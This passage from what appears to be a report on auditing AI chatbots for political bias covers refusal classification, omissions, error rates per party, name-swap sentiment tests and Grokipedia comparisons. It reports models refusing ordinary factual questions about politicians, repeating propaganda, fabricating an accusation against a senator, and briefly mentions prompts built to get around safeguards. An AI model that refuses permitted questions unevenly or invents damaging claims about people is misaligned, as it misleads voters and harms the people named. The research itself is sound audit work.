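An auditor can distinguish some of the reasons a model gives no answer. Failed requests appear in the request log, and a canned message is repeated word for word in reply to unrelated questions. Another AI model usually reads the replies to identify refusals in the model's own words. Honest ignorance is the hardest to identify, because a model can also learn in training to say it doesn't know. One check is to give the model a news article that contains the answer and see whether it still declines, which would rule out a lack of information as the reason.

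To find out what triggers Copilot's filter, Stanusch and colleagues changed one keyword at a time in otherwise identical questions. Across five languages, the filter blocked 91% of the versions with a keyword about US elections and 72% of those with one about EU elections. The same test with politicians' names would show whether a filter blocks questions about one party's politicians more often. Block rates also varied by language and date. In English, Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the EU election, compared with 23% in Greek. When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, they found by chance that the rate in English had fallen from 90% to 30%.

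Refusal rates can also differ between parties because of the subjects of the questions. If one party's politicians face more accusations of sexual violence, a model that avoids the subject will decline more questions about them, even if party has no effect on its refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares political requests with equally severe non-political ones to separate political refusals from general caution. An audit that compares parties similarly needs to match questions by subject.

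Many replies are neither clear refusals nor clear answers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and irrelevant output. It also compares each of three AI judges with the majority verdict of all three. GPT-4o, one of the judges, agreed with that majority, which included its own vote, on 97% of one model's replies but only 86% of another's.

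A politician's name can affect whether a detector labels a reply as a refusal. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), a study of how models discuss presidential candidates, used a popular detector that tended to label replies about Donald Trump as refusals more often than replies about Joe Biden. The researchers therefore replaced the names with "A" and "B" before running it. An audit of many politicians should also replace names with neutral labels, because the detector could otherwise create an apparent gap between parties.

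### Refusals about 2,371 political figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, applied several of these methods to named people. They analyzed 156,486 answers about 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name, in each of the six official UN languages it supported. The 14 models include two configurations of Google's Gemini, one with its adjustable safety filters off and one with them on the default setting. Everyone on the list had a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so the results provide little evidence about obscure politicians.

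Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three types. An *error refusal* is an error message in place of an answer. A *canned refusal* is text repeated word for word in at least a set number of replies. A *generated refusal* is any other reply that declines to answer. To find these, they used a separate AI model to compare each reply with a Wikipedia summary and classify it as a description of the same person, a description of someone else or a refusal.

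Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers, or about 5,200, and another 8.8% described the wrong person. The second figure covers only mistaken identity, not other factual errors, because the judging model was told to accept any description that "vaguely" matched and to ignore wrong dates and places. A biography of the right senator with an invented rape accusation would have passed. Noels and colleagues did not count wrong-person answers as refusals, reasoning that a company is unlikely to make its model hallucinate on purpose. They dropped these answers from further analysis as too unreliable, but an accuracy audit would have to count them as errors.

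Several models most often refused requests about people from their developer's own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures, and had very high refusal rates in Russian, often with canned messages. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more requests about people born in China than about those born elsewhere. Gemini with default filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, often with an error message. It refused more than Gemini with the filters off, but the two runs also used different versions of the model, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

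Some answers are mislabeled as refusals. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini answered that the name could mean the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut, and the judging model labeled this a refusal. In a party audit, such mistakes would inflate the refusal count more for whichever party had more politicians with common names. Some other "refusals" stated only that the model did not know the person. Noels and colleagues accept that these could be harmless, but add that a model may be treating people differently if it admits ignorance about some and invents facts about others.

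### Omissions and the 80% rule

To measure omissions, an auditor needs to know what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based this standard on agreement among the models. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label whether each description credited the person with advancing, or accused the person of harming, each item on three lists: the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a set of international crimes that includes corruption and terrorism. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description of a person made the same accusation, they counted its absence from any other model's description as an omission, and they applied the same rule to praise.

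In English, for instance, there was such agreement on at least one crime for 310 people born in developed countries outside the United States. GPT-4o left out at least one of the agreed crimes for 9% of them. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high omission rate for them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open.

These results are less certain than the ones on refusals. Models agreed about a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, so one omission changes a model's rate for that group by 11 percentage points. The panel of models was mostly Western, which may exaggerate omissions by the non-Western ones. Answer length probably matters as well, because a short answer has to leave something out whether or not the model avoids the subject. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had high omission rates and wrote the shortest answers,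 averaging 1,000 to 1,200 tokens, while DeepSeek averaged about 2,900.

An omission also does not show that anyone decided to hide a fact, because a model can omit it without a filter or instruction. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, point out that a model trained on state-censored text may be less likely to reflect the views the censors removed.

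### From birthplace to party

Noels and colleagues grouped people by birthplace, so their results can't show whether models treat parties differently. The researchers warn that a birthplace group can contain both government ministers and the dissidents those ministers jailed.

Most of the method would transfer easily to a comparison of parties. An auditor could ask about every member of one legislature in the same language, classify the refusals by type and compare the rates by party. A party gap in error messages or canned refusals would suggest a filter. If the gap were in generated refusals, the cause could be the model's training or a lack of information about some politicians. Comparing politicians with similar coverage would help distinguish these two causes.

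The audit would have to drop the 80% rule, however. Suppose every politician in an audit has one ethics reprimand on the official record. Models mention it in 90% of answers about party A's politicians, who are famous, and in 60% of answers about party B's lesser-known politicians. The true omission rates are 10% and 40%. Under the 80% rule, party A's reprimands count as expected facts but party B's don't, so the audit would find omissions about party A and none about party B. A better reference is a list of facts from official records, drawn up before anyone sees the answers. The auditor should also report omissions of damaging and favorable facts separately, since omitting a damaging fact helps the politician.

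Omissions can be common even when errors are rare. States United found that ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors on election questions fell from 8.2% in fall 2025 to 0% the following winter. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete candidate lists for nearly 90% of questions about races for governor. Researchers could easily check whether the missing candidates came disproportionately from one party, though many would probably be from minor parties.

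### Tests that compare political sides

Urman and Makhortykh (2025) found uneven refusals in earlier chatbots too. For *The silence of the LLMs*, they asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin's government, the Russian opposition, and US and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently declined questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search could find the information. It was also more prone than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. An audit would have needed to measure both refusals and errors to detect both problems. False claims were more common in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

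An article in the Kyiv Independent reports an even sharper split by language in a test of six models on seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, declined six of the seven questions (86%) in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven answers in Russian. A test only in English would have missed this propaganda, because Alice mostly refused to answer.

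Evidence on parties in democracies is more limited. *Hidden Persuaders* asked 18 models about the positive and negative aspects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics.

| Refused when asked about | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Positive aspects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Negative aspects | 35.6% | 16.9% |

If the two rows count equally, models declined about 26% of questions on Biden and 19% on Trump. The extra refusals were on requests for criticism, so the pattern favored Biden, although the averages alone could be taken as evidence that models avoid discussing Democrats. Refusal rates therefore mean little unless the auditor separates requests for favorable information from requests for damaging information. The test compared only two people, one of them the sitting president, and many of the questions called for argument as much as fact.

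*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) included requests for false stories about 50 members of the British Parliament, so declining was the right response. Three older models declined a significant number of these requests, most often about female Labour members and least often about male Conservatives. The pattern across groups was largely the same for all three. Fifty politicians are too few for firm conclusions about parties, and a model that more often declines to write false stories about Labour members might still answer ordinary questions about both parties equally often.

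Several 2026 studies compare refusals by topic, wording or user rather than by the politician's party, but they show that an auditor can't assume a model has a single refusal rate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models invented user biographies along with political topics. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 72% of the requests about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine, and two Llama models declined more often when the user seemed conservative. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Gemini declined 98% of Swiss ballot questions with a brief German prompt and 13% with one that gave the full context. The five commercial and open models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) declined between 1% (GPT-5.5) and 10% (Grok 4.3) of requests to argue one side of a political issue. If an audit asked more abortion questions about one party's politicians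 than about the other's, a model like Haiku could show a large party gap in refusals without reacting to party at all.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions about each party. The model answers 900 about party A and gets 90 wrong. It answers 600 about party B and gets 72 wrong.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 810 | 528 |
| Wrong | 90 | 72 |
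| Declined | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong, out of questions asked | 9% | 7.2% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 10% | 12% |
| Correct, out of questions asked | 81% | 52.8% |

Party A can accurately complain that there are more falsehoods about its politicians, while party B can accurately complain that answers about its politicians are less reliable and that voters get a correct one only about half the time. An auditor who publishes only one of the error rates is choosing which party appears to be treated worse, perhaps without noticing.

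Dropping refusals can still bias the comparison, because the questions a model declines may be harder than the ones it answers. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) raises a similar concern about dropping whole models, since models that decline may differ from those that don't. In its test, Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict favorability ratings for Kamala Harris but not for Trump.

In a study of political opinions, Timoneda either leaves refusals out or scores them as the midpoint of the opinion scale, reasoning that a both-sides answer leaves the user in the middle. Factual questions have no midpoint, so the second method doesn't work for them. The study also uses *Lee bounds*, which can be applied to factual questions and give the range in which the true result could lie, given the refusals.

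Suppose that the two sets of questions in the example are equally hard, and that the model would answer any question about party A that it would answer about party B. Then 600 of its 900 answers about party A are to questions it would also answer about party B, and the other 300 are to questions it would decline about party B. Party A's error rate on the 600 comparable questions could be anywhere from 0%, if all 90 of its errors are among the other 300, to 15%, if none are. Party B's rate is 12%, so either party could have the higher error rate.

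The auditor can narrow this range by asking each question about a matched pair of politicians, one from each party, and comparing errors only where the model answered both times. The auditor can report the pairs with one refusal separately. Rerunning the declined questions with an instruction to answer would produce more data, but, as with Convovo's forced voting recommendations, the results would show how the model responds to a prompt that few people use.

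### NewsGuard's monitor of false claims

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. According to Euronews (2025), it writes three prompts about each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In this table, the last two rows and the share refuted are calculated from NewsGuard's figures.

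| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it or declined | 49% | 35% |
| Repeated it, out of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard reported in its headline that the rate of false information had nearly doubled. It could have reported just as accurately that chatbots refuted more false claims than a year earlier, or that their failure rate, which NewsGuard had defined to include refusals, had fallen by 14 points.

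NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained web search, stopped declining questions and began repeating what they found on unreliable sites. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. According to The Decoder, the search chatbot Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024, declining none, and repeated 47% a year later. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated 20% of false claims and declined 5% of prompts. One month later they repeated 35% and declined none, so fewer refusals can account for at most 5 points of the 15-point increase. The choice of claims may account for much of the rest, since ten claims are a small sample and the news changes every month.

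The trade-off also varied by model. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% over the year, while Claude's stayed at 10%. Claude refused no questions in August 2025, so a chatbot can answer everything without repeating a third of the falsehoods put to it.

Later results are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average of just over 28% for January 2026. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots, which refuted the claims roughly three quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used strict scoring that counted muddled answers as failures. In one such answer, Meta AI endorsed a fake story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph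 that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context, and a scorer who agreed would report a lower failure rate from the same answers. None of these figures compares false claims about one party with false claims about another.

### How often models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from Artificial Analysis, measures what a model knows separately from how it responds when it doesn't know. Its main index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals, whereas NewsGuard's failure rate counts refusals and falsehoods equally. The benchmark's hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it in effect measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. This rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both older models, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

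Differences in how often models decline to answer could determine whether an audit finds a party gap. Suppose two models each can't correctly answer 100 of 1,000 questions about party A and 300 of 1,000 about party B, because party B has more newcomers. If one model guesses on 60% of those questions and declines the rest, it makes 60 errors about party A and 180 about party B. If the other guesses on only 4%, it makes 4 errors about party A and 12 about party B, a gap an audit could miss.

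| Out of 1,000 questions per party | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, guessing rate of 60% | 60 | 180 | 12 points |
| Declined, guessing rate of 60% | 40 | 120 | 8 points |
| Wrong, guessing rate of 4% | 4 | 12 | 0.8 points |
| Declined, guessing rate of 4% | 96 | 288 | 19.2 points |

The two models know equally little about party B. An audit of errors would find a gap of 12 points for the first model and less than 1 point for the second, where almost all of the difference appears as refusals. The example assumes a model guesses equally often about both parties. This may not be true if the model half recognizes the names of more politicians from one party.

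## Sentiment toward politicians

A model can answer every question about a politician, get every fact right and still leave readers with a better or worse impression than the facts support. Counts of errors and refusals miss slant that comes from wording, order and emphasis. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives the example of a well-received speech that contained controversial claims. A description that ends with the controversy leaves a worse impression than one that gives the same facts but ends with the good reception.

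Emphasis can have the same effect. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI model Grok writes. The introduction to Grokipedia's article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentions the backlash she faced for calling Israel a "racist state". An accuracy audit would not count this as an error, because the backlash happened.

The two main ways to measure sentiment are to run name swaps and to rate what models write about real politicians.

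### Name swaps

Name swaps with politicians go back to *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023). Zhou and Tan took about 244,000 news articles that mentioned either Donald Trump or Joe Biden but not both, replaced the name with that of another president, and had four models summarize both versions. The three models that wrote summaries in their own words mentioned Trump less often than Biden, Barack Obama or George W. Bush when summarizing otherwise identical articles. Zhou and Tan declined to call this "anti-Trump" because leaving a president's name out of a summary could help or hurt him, depending on the news.

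Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, applied the idea to far more politicians. They gave models sentences such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", with a politician's name in place of X, and asked them to label the sentiment toward that politician as positive, neutral or negative. The right label depends only on the wording, so it should be the same for every name.

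The 450 sentences came from European news and were split equally among positive, neutral and negative. The researchers dropped sentences that made sense for only one person, such as one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks, and wrote a male and a female version of the rest. They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians who appear often in the news, balanced across countries and from far left to far right. This produced 593,550 labels for each model in each language, or nearly 25 million across seven models and six languages.

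To measure how much the name matters, Elbouanani and colleagues calculate an inconsistency score:

$$IC = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of sentences, and $Y_i$ is the set of labels that sentence $i$ receives with all the different names. $H$ is the entropy of those labels, a measure of how mixed they are. If $p_k$ is the share of names that get label $k$, then $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, using logarithms to base 2. In an invented example, a model labels three sentences with ten names each:

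| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The inconsistency score is 0.57, the average of the last column. A score of 0 means that the name never changes the label. But a model that labels every sentence neutral also scores 0, so the researchers report accuracy as well. The score doesn't show which side benefits. If the five negative labels for sentence 3 moved from the right-wing names to the left-wing ones, the score would still be 0.57.

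To see which politicians the models favored, Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the sentiment labels by political alignment. Models rated the same sentences more positively when they named left, center-left and centrist politicians, and more negatively when they named right-wing and far-right ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o mini rating right-wing names lower than far-right ones in Arabic. The paper also lists identical significance values for GPT-4o mini in English and Chinese, probably a copying mistake, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on that model.

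The effect can be strong for individual politicians. If positive counts as +1 and negative as −1, a model that responded only to the wording would give every name an average near 0, because the sentences are balanced. Trump averaged −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and John F. Kennedy +0.13. Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, which means the models labeled most sentences with his name negative regardless of what the sentences said. A few extreme scores could lower the far-right average, but they could not have produced the researchers' result, because the significance test compares ranks.

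Larger models were better at the task but showed more bias. Llama 3 70B and Qwen-72B favored left-leaning names over far-right ones more strongly than their smaller versions did. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the patterns in their training text. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and most of the difference between left and right disappeared. This is good evidence that the politicians' identities had influenced the models' ratings. The remaining difference came partly from gender and nationality, since the models rated female names slightly higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower. Men made up 75% of the politicians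 overall and 90% of the far right, so gender probably accounted for a small part of the original gap.

An auditor can use invented names to hide politicians' identities from an AI scorer, just as neutral labels can hide them from a refusal detector. The questions put to the chatbot must still use real names, because it can't answer a question about a real senator under an invented one.

### The same motion from different parties

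Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, changed the party instead of the politician. They asked models to vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. Each model voted on each motion once with no party named and once for every party in that parliament, with the prompt attributing the motion to that party. The *Entity Bias Index* is the average change in the vote:

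$$\text{EBI}_l(x) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( R_l(x,i) - R_l(-,i) \big) \right) \times 100\%$$

$R_l(x,i)$ is model $l$'s vote on motion $i$ (1 for, 0 against) when the prompt attributes the motion to party $x$. $R_l(-,i)$ is its vote when the prompt names no party, and $n$ is the number of motions. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 540 of the same 1,000 when they are attributed to party $x$, the index is −6%.

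A negative index doesn't necessarily mean that the model disfavors that party. If support falls to 540 whichever party the prompt names, the model is less willing to back any motion with a party label, and there is no gap between parties. Some results look like this. Mistral 7B was much less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, and so was DeepSeek 7B with Spanish parties. By contrast, Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions from all the Spanish parties.

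In most of the other models, the clearest drops in support were for right-wing and far-right parties, including the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and followed ideology less closely.

The results of this test are harder to interpret than those of the one with sentiment labels, because a party's name can carry information about a motion. A vaguely worded call to review asylum procedures probably means something different from a far-right party than from a green one, and a human legislator might also vote differently depending on which party proposed it. Chen and colleagues limited persuasive language by using only the part of each motion that proposes an action, but the proposals can still be vague. Most of the models they tested were also small, and current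 ones may behave differently.

### Rating what models write

Few people ask a chatbot to label sentences or vote on motions, so other researchers rate the text that models write about real politicians. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) had 20 chat models write about 290 public figures. These figures included US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. Each model wrote 15 texts per person in response to neutral prompts, such as a request for the most important facts. GPT-4o mini then labeled each text as negative, neutral or positive toward the person.

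The chat models wrote more positively about left-of-center figures than about right-of-center ones. Base models, which have not been fine-tuned, showed a much smaller difference in the same direction.

Part of the gap could come from GPT-4o mini, which rated the texts. It was one of the seven models in the name-swap study, where it rated otherwise identical sentences more negatively when they contained right-wing names. The method Rozado describes does not hide the names. Rozado published the texts and labels, so anyone could test this explanation by replacing the names and rating the texts again.

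Using the same model as writer and rater has a different weakness, because the method will miss any praise of a politician that the model rates as neutral. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), each of 19 models described 3,991 political figures without any hint that the researchers were looking for slant. In a new conversation, it then rated how favorable each description was.

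### Grokipedia's politicians

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the largest comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia by US party. It covers the biographies of 1,614 past and present Democratic and Republican politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's *lean* is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second. The table shows how Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia in February 2026, when the sample had 1,162 politicians. The results in November were nearly the same.

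| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies that lean further right on Grokipedia | 89% | 53% |
| Difference in "author supports conservatives" | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Difference in "author supports liberals" | +0.002 | +0.043 |
| Difference in lean | +0.126 | +0.001 |

On these averages, Grokipedia seems to favor Republicans and treat Democrats much as Wikipedia does. But the averages hide differences within the parties. For the 1,022 politicians with roll-call scores, which run from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), Koch and Posztos found that

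$$\text{difference in lean} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{roll-call score}$$

For a Republican at +0.5, Grokipedia's biography leans about 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's. For a Democrat at −0.6, it leans about 0.07 further left. The two encyclopedias match at about −0.3, and the differences for Democrats on either side of that point roughly cancel out. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideological differences rather than favoring a party. They also found no clear sign that it favored Republicans whose races had drawn spending from a political action committee funded by Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. That test included only 27 such candidates.

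Koch and Posztos caution that their classifier can't distinguish describing a position from taking a side. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier puts the probability that the writer supports conservatives at nearly 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and nearly 0 for Wikipedia's. The phrase is accurate, although "pro-life" is the movement's own term. If Grokipedia simply writes more about what politicians believe, its biographies would score as leaning further in each politician's direction without taking anyone's side. The result also held when the researchers compared only articles of similar length, but such articles can still differ in how much they say about beliefs. People would have to read a sample of the sentences to settle the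 question.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* measured favorability more directly. Four AI models rated articles about 1,394 government members from many countries on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. The second result doesn't necessarily contradict Koch and Posztos, who found that the most liberal Democrats' biographies move left, because text can sound more liberal without being more favorable. A biography that dwells on a progressive's views and the backlash to them, as Jayapal's does, could score as both more liberal and less favorable. The two studies also covered different countries.

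The four raters differed widely on how much bias there was. Claude rated 25% of the articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% that way. All four gave the same rating only 24% of the time. But all four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Comparisons between texts therefore seem more reliable than any single rater's count of biased articles, though no human ratings confirm either.

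### When politicians' records differ

Politicians don't all deserve the same sentiment, which is the main objection to treating a sentiment gap as bias. Suppose a model writes accurate profiles that average −1 for politicians convicted of bribery and +0.2 for everyone else. If five of party A's 50 politicians have convictions and only one of party B's 50 does, the averages are

$$\frac{45 \times 0.2 - 5}{50} = 0.08 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{49 \times 0.2 - 1}{50} = 0.18.$$

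Party A's lower sentiment score reflects its politicians' records. The model could equalize the two parties' scores only by leaving out convictions or adding praise that party A's politicians haven't earned.

This objection applies to both Rozado's comparison and a test in *Whose Side Are You On?* by Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026). They asked nine models to respond to 4,600 social media posts by politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries. Most models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose posts by Russia's ruling party. But the posts differ in content, so a reader with no feelings about either country could react the same way.

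An auditor could adjust for convictions, ethics findings and other facts on the official record. This adjustment works less well for achievements and failures that voters disagree about, such as whether a tax cut was a success. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* pairs counterparts such as Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asks a model for the same praise and criticism of each. GPT-5.5 then judged how evenly the two answers used rhetoric, on a scale where 100% means no visible bias in any pair. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47%, GPT-5.5 itself 38% and Grok 4.3 25%. These low scores suggest that models often treat the two sides differently. However, Obama and Reagan had different presidencies, so identical treatment isn't necessarily accurate.

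The Grokipedia studies avoid this problem by comparing two texts about the same politician, whose record is the same in both. However, they can show only how Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, the raters judged Wikipedia's articles somewhat more favorable to politicians from socially liberal parties.

Name swaps avoid the objection more completely. Trump and Kennedy had very different records, but a sentence that praises X for helping to end a conflict is equally positive with either name in place of X. A model that labels it negative for Trump has misclassified it, even if a negative view of Trump would be justified.

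Swapping names makes a test less realistic. It works only with sentences general enough to fit anyone, while much of the slant in a real answer comes from which facts the model selects. An auditor cannot swap the name in "Tell me about Kamala Harris" and expect the same facts to apply. Zhou and Tan's method is a reasonable compromise, since the model writes freely but both summaries have the same source article. An auditor could similarly give a model the record of an invented politician, change only the party, and ask for a short profile.

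Researchers can also ask readers whether they approve of an answer, instead of checking whether sentiment is equal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested whether people on both sides of US political issues approve of the same answer. Answers written for both sides received more than 90% of the approval that one-sided answers received from their own side. With this method, researchers don't have to decide how much praise each politician deserves, but readers on both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong.

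### Sentiment gaps and error gaps

A sentiment gap is not good evidence of an error gap. GPT-4o mini rated sentences more negatively when they contained the names of far-right politicians, but in the German test of leading questions, the larger GPT-4o was most accurate about the far-right AfD. These are different models and tasks, but if negative sentiment reliably came with more errors, GPT-4o should have been less accurate about the AfD.

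*Polistemics* offers a closer comparison because it scored the same answers for faithfulness to a source and for impartiality. The gaps between German parties came mainly from faithfulness and from how well the models expressed uncertainty, while impartiality contributed little. But when the source was clear and overall scores were nearly even, all three models still differed between parties in how much they sanitized positions, especially those of the AfD and Die Linke. A gap in accuracy could therefore appear with little gap in slant, or the reverse.

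Making a model more truthful might even increase its political slant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's possible answers during training. Reward models trained to score true statements above false ones also tended to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. Differences in writing style probably explained this for one of the four datasets but not for the other three. The statements concerned policy rather than politicians, so the finding is not direct evidence about errors by party.

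A low slant score doesn't mean a model won't fabricate claims. Rozado ranked 20 chat models by slant, combining sentiment with three other measures, and found that a small version of Gemma was the least slanted. Another model in the Gemma family invented an accusation against Senator Blackburn.

Sentiment may help predict which kind of error a model makes. If a model tends to describe a politician negatively, it might be more likely to invent a scandal than an award when it lacks a fact about them. An auditor could test this by measuring sentiment toward each politician with prompts that differ only in the name, then checking whether politicians with lower scores have a larger share of harmful errors in open-ended answers. The auditor should compare politicians with similar coverage, because fame could create a misleading correlation. Models may have both stronger associations with famous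 names and more real scandals to confuse or exaggerate.

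## Unequal coverage in training data and search results

Language models make more errors about subjects that rarely appear in their training data. If one party has more little-known politicians than another, a model will probably make more errors about that party, even if it handles every name the same way. An auditor can adjust for this, but whether the adjustment is fair depends on why the coverage differs.

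### Rare facts and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect with trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with public training data, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

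When people answered similar questions with the background text in front of them, they did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model twice, once on a large collection of web text and once on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that having more relevant documents in the training data improves accuracy.

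Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of popularity. They asked ten models 14,000 questions, and accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of question. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right, and a far smaller model got about 15%. Popularity mattered little for questions about someone's country, which a model can often guess from the name, and much more for questions about occupations.

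These models are old, but newer, more accurate ones show the same pattern. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factual accuracy scores for long texts ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular subjects as on rare ones.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low for small models and rare topics, rises steadily as the model or the amount of text about the topic grows, and then levels off. If the curve also holds for politicians, the gap between two parties with unequal coverage would be largest for models of middling ability, because very weak models get nearly everything wrong about both parties' backbenchers and very strong ones get nearly everything right. However, model size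 and topic frequency explained only about 60% of the variation in the 16 models used to fit the curve.

The strongest models may now have learned most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it when asked. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely viewed ones, but the gap in recall was far larger. Recall was also harder when a question was worded differently from the training text, so an auditor who uses only one wording may underestimate how much a model knows about obscure politicians.

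*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest recalled at least one verified answer 97% to 98% of the time, but even they often left out some of the accounts. As models improve, unequal coverage may therefore show up less as errors and more as omissions.

Unequal coverage can also lead a model to decline to answer. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that both GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave fewer correct answers as subjects became more obscure. Llama 2 gave more false answers about obscure subjects, but GPT-4 gave fewer because it more often said that it didn't know.

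### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues argue that a newly pre-trained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

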